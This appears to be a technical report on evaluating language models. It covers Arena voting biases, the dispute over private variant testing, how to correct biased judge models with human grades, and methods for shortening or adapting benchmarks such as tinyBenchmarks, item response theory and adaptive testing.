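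This reasoning can fail if A is better at code and C at poetry, because the result then depends on what visitors ask. The ratings are also noisy. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a 95% confidence interval of about ±22 points. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given all the models' intervals.

### What voters reward

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, and visitors often can't tell whether an answer is correct. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, tested how much presentation affects votes by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. Fitting the model estimates how much these features affect votes and removes their effect from the ratings. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while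 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The adjustment can overcorrect, since some long answers win because they contain more useful information.

Voters have other biases too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in votes from battles that the site had inserted into ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both the same way it corrected for style.

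### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the more serious charge that Arena's rules favored a few large companies. They examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see their ratings and publish only the best. They counted 27 such variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many noisy ratings inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equal variants and 1,000 votes each, the top rating would be about 22 points too high on average.

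Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected to several of the claims and pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that may publish the higher rating can still benefit from the noise.

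The two sides disagreed more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes only from luck.

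New votes don't remove the advantage of picking the variant that voters really prefer. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may have been real. Arena considers it good that companies can find their best model this way. This helps users less if the chosen variant is good mainly at pleasing Arena's voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

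Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. Companies see the requests that visitors send to their models and can train on them. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles. Adding the 8.9% that Singh and colleagues counted separately for fully open-source models brings their estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

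To measure how much the data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests graded by a judge model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

Another complaint was that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on old requests and opponents, so it may not be comparable with a new model's.

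Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that a company tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" score until it collects enough votes after release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and reweights votes to offset unequal sampling. But a company may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena reports those results only to that company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban hiding scores and to limit testing to, for example, three variants at a time.

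### Models as judges

A judge model can grade thousands of answers overnight, and evaluators use it in two main ways. In pairwise grading, the judge reads a request and two answers and picks the better one, like an Arena voter. The results can go into the same Bradley-Terry formula. In rubric grading, the judge checks one answer against a list of criteria. A rubric for a letter to a landlord might ask whether the letter states the fault, mentions the date of the first complaint and requests a repair by a certain day. Rubrics show more clearly why an answer lost points, but they miss any quality their authors forgot to list.

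To check a judge, evaluators have people grade some of the same answers. Overall agreement can be misleading. If people pass 90% of the answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Evaluators learn more by measuring separately how often the judge passes answers that people pass (its sensitivity) and how often it fails answers that people fail (its specificity).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how errors of both kinds distort a score:

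judge's pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

In their example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). A model whose true pass rate is 40% then scores 54%, while one with a true rate of 90% scores 84%. The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 30. Grading more answers doesn't reduce this error.

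The formula assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of error on every model's answers, but several biases can break this assumption:

- **Position.** Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 20% of pairs. If two models are equally good, the one that always comes first will win 60% of the time. Evaluators can run each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the cost of grading.
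- **Length.** A judge may favor long answers, as people sometimes do. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto built a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a chatbot test that uses a judge model, to reduce this effect.
- **The judge's own answers.** In a study from September 2026, Arena found that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answer in 40% of pairs, a judge with that bias would choose its own in 68%.

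A judge model's bias towards its own answers is the hardest bias to remove, because hiding the models' names doesn't change which kinds of answers the judge rates highly. A judge may also accept a mistake that it would have made itself. Using a judge from a different company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but that judge may still favor some models over others.

Lee and colleagues compared several recent judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena on six older models, whose win rates ranged from 21% to 85%. GPT-4.1 put all six in the right order in 86% of trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 7%, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Gemini reversed an average of one of the 15 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.867).

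A judge trained on human votes can predict them better than a general-purpose model. Arena trained a model on millions of its votes to score answers, and reports that it predicts people's preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Arena launched rankings using this approach in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Such a judge will also learn the voters' bias toward style, unless its makers correct for it.

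### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

An evaluator can keep the cheap judge and use a small human-graded sample to estimate its error. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and then

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it passes 78% and people pass 73%. The judge is 5 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected rate is 80 − 5 = 75%.

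The correction is itself only an estimate. Suppose the judge and the people disagree on 18 of the 200 answers, or 9%. The judge must have wrongly passed 14 and wrongly failed 4 to end up 10 passes too high. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a variance for this method, with a part from the judge's grades and a part from the sample:

standard error = √( 0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 + (0.09 − 0.05²) / 200 ) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

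The 200 human grades alone would give 73% with a standard error of 3.1 points. People would have to grade about 435 answers to get the standard error down to 2.1 points without the judge. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the second term, so having the judge grade another 10,000 answers would make almost no difference.

### When the correction saves little

The benefit depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

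corrected rate = human pass rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the plain method, 73 + (80 − 78) = 75, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. The table shows the standard error in the example at different levels of disagreement. In every case, the judge is 5 points too generous on the sample. Human grades alone give a standard error of 3.1 points.

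| Answers on which judge and people disagree | Plain correction (points) | Best weight (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 9% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 3.1 |

At 20% disagreement, the plain correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Choosing the best weight prevents this loss, but at 30% disagreement the judge adds almost nothing.

The method also reduces only human work, as Ling and colleagues note of judge-based methods in general, because the tested model still has to produce all the answers. If a human grade costs $10, avoiding 235 of them saves $2,350. Generating about 9,600 extra answers would cost about $770 at 8 cents each, but over $19,000 for agent tasks at $2 each, excluding the cost of the judge. Someone evaluating agents would usually do better to buy more human grades.

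A related correction estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human sample, then solves the pass-rate formula above for the true rate. Lee and colleagues tested whether current judges are good enough for it. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat human grades alone. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met this requirement on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. Arena votes may be harder to predict, partly because people disagree about which answer is better.

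A small human sample can make a ranking worse. The table shows how often Lee and colleagues recovered the exact order of the six Chatbot Arena models.

| Judge | Share of data used as human sample | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's own order was already mostly right, so the small sample added more noise than it removed bias.

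### Whose answers people should grade

Correcting by sensitivity and specificity is often less precise than prediction-powered inference. In the example with 10,000 answers, it gives 75.8% with a standard error of 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it can still work when the human-graded sample has a different pass rate from the test. If the 200 human-graded answers came from an older model that passes only half the time, the same judge would overstate the sample's pass rate by 11.6 points, because the sample would contain more bad answers that could be wrongly passed. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that amount and report 68%, while correcting by sensitivity and specificity would still give about 76%.

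This works only if the judge treats both models' answers alike, which a judge that favors its own answers does not do. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one human-graded sample across models without evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for each. When two models are nearly tied, even a small leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. The safest approach is to have people grade a random sample of each model's answers, though this multiplies the human work by the number of models.

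Rare failures are another difficult case. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, with at most about a 5% risk of certifying a model whose rate is not. If the limit is 10% unsafe answers, and a judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones, a model exactly at the limit would have 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 13.5% of its answers flagged. Because the judge's error rates are estimates, the evaluator has to set a stricter threshold than 13.5%. With 10,000 judged answers and 200 human grades, 14 of them "unsafe", the paper's formula gives a threshold of 10.7%.

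A model would then need a true failure rate of about 6.7% to have an even chance of passing. With the 200 human grades alone, it would need 6.5%, so this fairly accurate judge barely helps. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, 9.3% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap", and found it in their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than their own method, but it didn't close the gap either. More human grades would narrow it. Evaluators can also learn more from each grade by including more unsafe answers, since 14 examples give only a rough estimate of how many the judge misses.

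## Can a small fixed set of questions stand in for a whole benchmark?

A shorter test saves money on both generating the model's answers and grading them, while a cheap judge saves only on grading. Ling and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, a field that has grown rapidly since 2024. Some methods choose questions during the test, but the simpler ones give every model the same questions, chosen beforehand.

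Bowyer and colleagues describe the task as two steps. The evaluator starts with results from source models, which have already answered all N items of the benchmark, and then has to

1. choose a subset of n items, and
2. find a rule that predicts a model's full-benchmark score from its answers to those n items.

A new model, called the target model, then answers only the questions in the subset. The simplest way to estimate its full benchmark score is to average its scores on those questions, but better methods exist.

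### Why a few items can be enough

The table shows invented results for five models on ten items, with 1 for a right answer.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
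| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The columns for items 1 to 5 are almost identical, as are those for items 6 to 8 and for items 9 and 10. An evaluator could therefore run only items 1, 6 and 9, and weight them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to match the sizes of the three groups. The weighted average predicts every score exactly except C's, which comes out at 50%. A plain average of the three items would do worse, giving A and B 67% each and the other three models 33%.

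Suppose a new model gets items 1 and 9 right and item 6 wrong. Its predicted score is 70%. But if it would fail items 2 to 5, its true score is 30%. The prediction depends on new models having the same pattern of successes as the source models.

Real benchmarks contain similar repetition. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give examples from the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Two problems ask about the relative sizes of the same three lockers, one going from largest to smallest and the other from smallest to largest. Another two, one about a coin collection and one about points on a history test, share no wording, but models had similar results on both.

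### Random and stratified sampling

Random sampling doesn't need source models. If a model's accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 100 random items has a standard error of 4.6 points, so it is off by about 3.7 points on average.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator draws nearly the same number of items from each part of the benchmark, such as each of MMLU's 57 subjects. This prevents a sample from having too many law questions by chance, but it usually reduces the noise only a little. Suppose a benchmark is half psychology and half law, and a model scores 80% on psychology and 50% on law. With 100 items, taking exactly 50 from each subject lowers the standard error from 4.8 to 4.5 points. Most of the noise comes from differences between items within a subject, which stratifying by subject can't remove.

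### Anchor Points

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) proposed choosing items that represent groups of other items. The method compares items by how confident each model is in the right answer. On six text-classification benchmarks, across 87 combinations of model and prompt, 1 to 30 of these items gave more accurate rankings than the same number of random ones.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to right and wrong answers. It treats each item as a column of zeros and ones, as in the table above, and groups the columns into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. K-means starts with a provisional center for each cluster, assigns every column to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its columns, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The subset consists of the item nearest to each center, weighted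 by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

The clusters may not suit a model with unusual strengths. When Maia Polo and colleagues tried the method on 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance, its errors on MMLU grew more than those of the alternatives they tested.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It describes each test-taker by an ability θ and each item by a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

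chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly that chance changes with ability. If *a* = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. If *a* = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item does little to separate the two models. Even some strong models fail an item with low discrimination, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out. One possible reason is a wrong answer key.

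Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, by searching for the values that make the source models' results most probable. For a target model, the evaluator keeps the item values fixed and looks for the ability that best explains its answers on the subset. The formula then gives the model's chance of success on every item it hasn't seen, so that

predicted score = (right answers on the subset + sum of the chances on all other items) / N

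Suppose a model answers 100 items from a 14,000-item benchmark and gets 70 right, and its estimated probabilities of answering each of the other 13,900 correctly add up to 9,500. Its predicted score on the whole benchmark is (70 + 9,500) / 14,000, or 68.4%.

Describing each model by a single ability is often too simple. In the table of invented results, B beats D on items 1 to 5 but loses to it on items 6 to 8, which no single ranking by ability would explain. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore allow each model several abilities and give each item a separate discrimination for each ability.

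### tinyBenchmarks

tinyBenchmarks combines clustering with item response theory. It clusters items by their estimated difficulty and discriminations instead of by the raw columns of zeros and ones, which should make the clusters less dependent on particular source models. It then makes two predictions, one from the weighted anchor items and one from the formula for unseen items, and mixes them:

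weight of the anchor prediction = bias² / (bias² + variance)

The bias is the typical error of the item-response prediction, which may remain no matter how long the test is. The variance is the squared standard error of the anchor prediction, which shrinks as the subset grows. With a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 2.2, the anchor prediction gets 45% of the weight. With a quarter as many items, its standard error doubles and its weight falls to 17%.

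Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of downloadable models, which then combined six benchmarks. They used three quarters of the models as source models and predicted the scores of the rest, the target models. The average error was about 2 points, both for the whole leaderboard with 100 items per benchmark (600 of about 29,000) and for MMLU alone with 100 of its 14,000 items. In one random split with 99 target models, the error on MMLU stayed within 4 points for all but one very weak model. These results date from early 2024, and Maia Polo and colleagues recommend updating the items regularly with results from newer models.

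Random sampling alone could achieve most of the reduction from 14,000 items to 100. For a model with 70% accuracy, about 330 random items would also give an average error of 2 points, so the clustering and item response theory saved roughly 230 items per model.

### metabench and EssenceBench

metabench, a method from 2025, uses item response theory to look for informative items instead of representative ones. For an item with discrimination a, on which a model has a chance P of success,

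information = a² × P × (1 − P)

This quantity, called Fisher information, is highest when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 14 times as much information about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty as about a model two units stronger, which almost always gets it right. metabench divides the range of abilities into bands, picks the most informative item for each, and fits smooth curves to estimate the full benchmark score from the results. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reports that metabench shrank the Open LLM Leaderboard to less than 3% of its size. But metabench used results from more than 5,000 models to do so.

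EssenceBench, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches for a good subset by trial and error. It first removes items that are worded much like another item or are solved by nearly the same models. A genetic algorithm then starts with random subsets and measures how well a fitted curve predicts full-benchmark scores from each one. It combines pairs of good subsets, swaps a few items at random and repeats. The table compares the methods by root mean squared error in percentage points, which gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error does.

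| Benchmark | Items in subset | Random | metabench | EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | 500 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 100 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 500 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the random subsets and kept the best subset, so this baseline did far better than a plain average of 50 random answers would. EssenceBench beat it only slightly on HellaSwag with 50 items, but by much more with 500.

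The method's best-known claim is that 50 of HellaSwag's 10,000 items are enough to keep 95% of models within 5% of their true place in the ranking. It appears in the abstract of the conference version, *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and in the 2025 version, whose detailed results contradict it. In those results, 50 items kept only 74% of models within 5%, and 95% within 10%. Keeping 96% within 5% took 150 items, still less than half the 350 that metabench needed. In a ranking of 400 models, a 5% shift is 20 places, so even 150 items wouldn't be enough to tell which of two neighboring models is better.

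### Scales++

Scales++ doesn't need results from earlier models. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of social science. Scales++ clusters items with similar demands and picks one from each cluster. To predict a target model's score, it combines a weighted average of the model's scores on these items with an estimate of how the model's success falls as each demand rises. A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, uses a small neural network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings and can rate every item on the leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

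Bean and colleagues tested the method on the 95 newest of the same 395 models, drawing a single subset from all 28,659 leaderboard items. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, and its preparation column gives the number of language model calls per benchmark item.

| Method | Preparation | 143 items (0.5%) | 287 items (1%) | 573 items (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering on 300 source models | 300 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
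| Clustering on 16 source models | 16 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Scales++ | 16 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Scales++ Lite | 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

According to the abstract, Scales++ has an error of 2.9 points with 143 items, slightly higher than in the table. Bean and colleagues emphasize that the method needs only 16 calls per item instead of about 300. But clustering on the results of 16 source models needed no more calls and was more accurate on the two larger subsets, so results from a few models may be more useful than ratings.

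The reported advantage over random sampling is also doubtful. The random baseline had an error of about 8 points at every subset size, although random noise should have halved as the subset grew from 143 to 573 items. One possible cause is that the random sample and the leaderboard weight the benchmarks differently. MMLU and HellaSwag make up 84% of the items, so a random sample consists mostly of those two, while the leaderboard score counts all six benchmarks equally.

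Scales++ has a clearer advantage on a new benchmark that is expensive to run, because rating a task requires only its text. If each rating uses 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, then at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 16 ratings would cost about 60 cents, while running 16 source models on the task could cost $32 even with caching. However, Bean and colleagues tested the method only on short questions, so it is unclear whether such ratings predict success on long agent tasks.

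### Selecting items for a regression

Bowyer and colleagues point out that statisticians already have tools for both steps. Feature selection, which finds the most useful inputs for a prediction, can choose the items, and multiple regression can predict the full score from the answers to them. Each source model is one example, with its answers as the inputs and its full score as the output.

They choose items by a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the table of invented results, items 1 and 2 share 0.97 bits of information, so knowing a model's result on one settles the other. Items 1 and 6 share only 0.02 bits. The method begins with the item whose results share the most information with the full scores. It then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value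 of

information shared with the full score / average information shared with the items already chosen

This favors informative items that don't repeat each other. In practice, it mostly selects items of medium difficulty.

For the prediction, Bowyer and colleagues use ridge regression, which gives each item a weight and adds up the weights of the items a model gets right. With 30 source models and 100 items, many different sets of weights would fit the known scores perfectly. Ridge regression resolves this by adding a penalty for large weights:

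quantity to minimize = sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of squared weights

To choose λ, the strength of the penalty, the method leaves out one source model at a time and checks how well the others predict its score.

Kernel ridge regression also takes account of pairs of items, since getting both right may indicate more, or less, than the two successes separately. A subset of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, but the method doesn't need to list them. It compares the target model with each source model using

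similarity = (number of subset items that both get right + 1)²

and predicts the target's score as a weighted sum of these similarities, with one weight per source model.

### How well the regression works

Bowyer and colleagues used results from 448 models on seven benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and from about 80 models on six benchmarks of HELM Lite. They chose 15, 30 or 50 source models spread over the range of scores, and used 5, 10 or 15% of each benchmark's items. They repeated each experiment with five random splits of the models. The table shows the results for the seven leaderboard benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10% of the items.

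| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their selection with kernel ridge | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with kernel ridge | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| Plain average of random items | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 4.9 | 0.74 |

The method put about 8% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with an average of 11.5% for random samples. A plain random sample would need about 27% of the items to match the error the method achieved with 10%. This saving is much smaller than headline figures such as "200 times fewer" suggest.

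Anchor Points did worse than the random average. A single answer may be given the weight of a large cluster, so one lucky correct answer can raise the predicted score considerably. The items it selected also varied a lot between splits. Predicting with kernel ridge regression instead of cluster weights improved both Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, and a regression on randomly chosen items is hard to improve on.

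The method remained accurate on unfamiliar model families. In a separate test on six of the leaderboard benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues left a whole family, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the source models and then predicted its members' scores. The root mean squared error stayed at 1.9 points, and Kendall's tau fell from 0.81 to 0.80.

With only 15 source models, the method did poorly, and tinyBenchmarks gave lower errors, although its rankings were less reliable. The problem is that some items look informative by chance when there are few source models. If the results on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro items were coin tosses, about six items would still separate the best eight of 15 source models from the other seven with at most one exception. With 30 source models, almost certainly no item would separate the upper half from the lower half this well. For the same reason, the regression's advantage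 shrinks as the number of items in the subset grows relative to the number of source models.

The selection method also had no advantage on two summarization datasets with graded scores instead of right and wrong answers, where it was no more consistent than searching through random subsets. In another experiment, Bowyer and colleagues chose coding items using models' success on a single attempt, then predicted the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts. Anchor Points with ridge regression worked best with 10 or 15% of the items, probably because an item of medium difficulty on one attempt can be easy with 64.

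### The cost of the source models

Published comparisons often leave out the cost of running the source models. If an evaluator has to run 30 source models on the full benchmark before using a 10% subset, the subset saves money overall only once it has been used on 34 target models. On GAIA, where the median run cost $140, the source runs would cost $4,200, and the subset would save $126 on each later model. If only a dozen models will be tested, random sampling is cheaper.

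A small fixed subset is more worthwhile for a developer who tests hundreds of checkpoints during training. Early checkpoints can serve as source models, although these methods can fail badly on models much stronger than their source models. The source results may also be free. Hugging Face has published item-level results for thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which helps explain why so many of these studies use it. But evaluators who use these results have to run target models with the same prompt and marking rule, or the subset's results won't be comparable between source and target models.

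### Shortening and repairing a benchmark

A good short test reproduces the full benchmark's score, including any faults in that score. If 5% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, an accurate short test should predict a score of only 95% for a perfect model. Removing the faulty items from the short test would raise the model's predicted score to 100%. Error is usually measured against the full benchmark's score, so this would count as a 5-point error even though 100% is more accurate.

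Some methods filter a benchmark's items and report the score on what remains. Ling and colleagues treat these as a borderline case of shortening. Some keep only difficult items, or only those that separate models well. The resulting test may be more useful, but agreement with the original benchmark's score can't show that. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as an expert review of the removed items.

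Evaluators should repair a benchmark before shortening it. They can then regrade the source models' stored answers and choose the subset from the repaired benchmark, so that the short test predicts the corrected score.

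## Can a test choose its questions for each model and stop early?

A fixed short test gives every model the same questions, so a strong model answers many that it was almost certain to get right. An adaptive test instead chooses each question based on the model's answers so far, as some computerized exams for people do. It chooses from a bank of questions whose difficulty and discrimination the evaluator has already estimated from source models' results.

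### The loop

The software repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far, starting from an average ability of 0.
2. Choose the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Run the item and mark the answer.
4. Update the ability estimate and its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

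Step 2 uses the same measure of information as metabench, a²P(1 − P). For example, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, so the item's information is 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. If the difficulty is −2 instead, the chance rises to 98.9% and the information falls to 0.024, about 1/23 as much.

These values add up over the test, and they determine its precision:

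standard error of the ability = 1 / √(total information)

Reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 45 items like the first or more than 1,000 like the second. If the well-matched items had a discrimination of 3 instead of 1.5, 45 of them would reduce the standard error to 0.1.

Suppose the bank has items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the software starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model gets it right, its estimated ability rises to 0.49, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate drops to 0.13. The steps get smaller as answers accumulate.

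### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested this method on models still in training. They used results from 102 models to calibrate an item bank for each of six benchmarks, then evaluated 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models.

They compared adaptive tests with random items, scored either by the percentage of right answers or by estimated ability. The rank error in the table is the average number of places between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of similar skills. The fluctuation is the total size of all the rises and falls between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over training, so a steady rise would give about 1.

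| Items | Rank error: random, % right | Rank error: random, ability | Rank error: adaptive | Fluctuation: random, % right | Fluctuation: random, ability | Fluctuation: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

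Most of the improvement in rank came from scoring by ability, and adaptive selection added little once the test had 500 items. But adaptive selection was the main reason the training curves were smoother, which matters to developers who want to know whether their latest change helped.

This answers an earlier criticism by Madaan and colleagues, who called item response theory a "false promise" because short tests based on it made scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for fixed tests. With 100 items, the fluctuation was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, which was worse than for random items, and 6.1 for the adaptive test.

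Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items, since a wrong answer key usually lowers an item's discrimination. On MMLU, 100-item adaptive tests contained an average of 0.01 items known to be mislabeled, compared with 0.75 for random tests. These counts probably miss many faulty items, since an error rate of 6.49% would put six or seven in a random test, but the difference between the two methods is still large.

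### ATLAS

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to finished models. Its system, ATLAS, uses results from more than 3,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 90% for calibration and the rest for testing. It adds a term for lucky guesses to the item response formula. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid using the same items every time. The test stops when the standard error falls to a chosen level, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

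On HellaSwag, with a bank of 5,600 items and a target standard error of 0.1, ATLAS stopped after 41 items on average. Its ability estimates differed by an average of 0.157 from those based on the whole bank, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3.

That error is about twice what the target implies, because normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.1 would average 0.08. Relaxing the target to 0.3 barely changed the error, which was 0.165 after 30 items. The excess error may come from discriminations that were too high, or from the different estimation methods that ATLAS uses for the short test and the whole bank. On TruthfulQA, the error was 0.064 after 48 items, in line with the target. An evaluator should therefore check the reported standard error against some full runs before relying on it.

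The ability estimate can also be converted back to a predicted percentage of right answers. On HellaSwag, the prediction was off by 2.0 points with ATLAS's 41 items, 2.4 points with 100 random items and 1.9 points with tinyBenchmarks' 97. ATLAS therefore needed less than half as many items as the other short tests for similar accuracy, a much smaller reduction than the one relative to the full bank.

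### Why ability gives a different ranking

When Li and colleagues ranked models by ability instead of accuracy, 23% moved by more than ten places on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag. Both rankings used the whole question bank, so shortening the test didn't cause these changes. Ten places is only about 0.3% of a list of more than 3,000 models.

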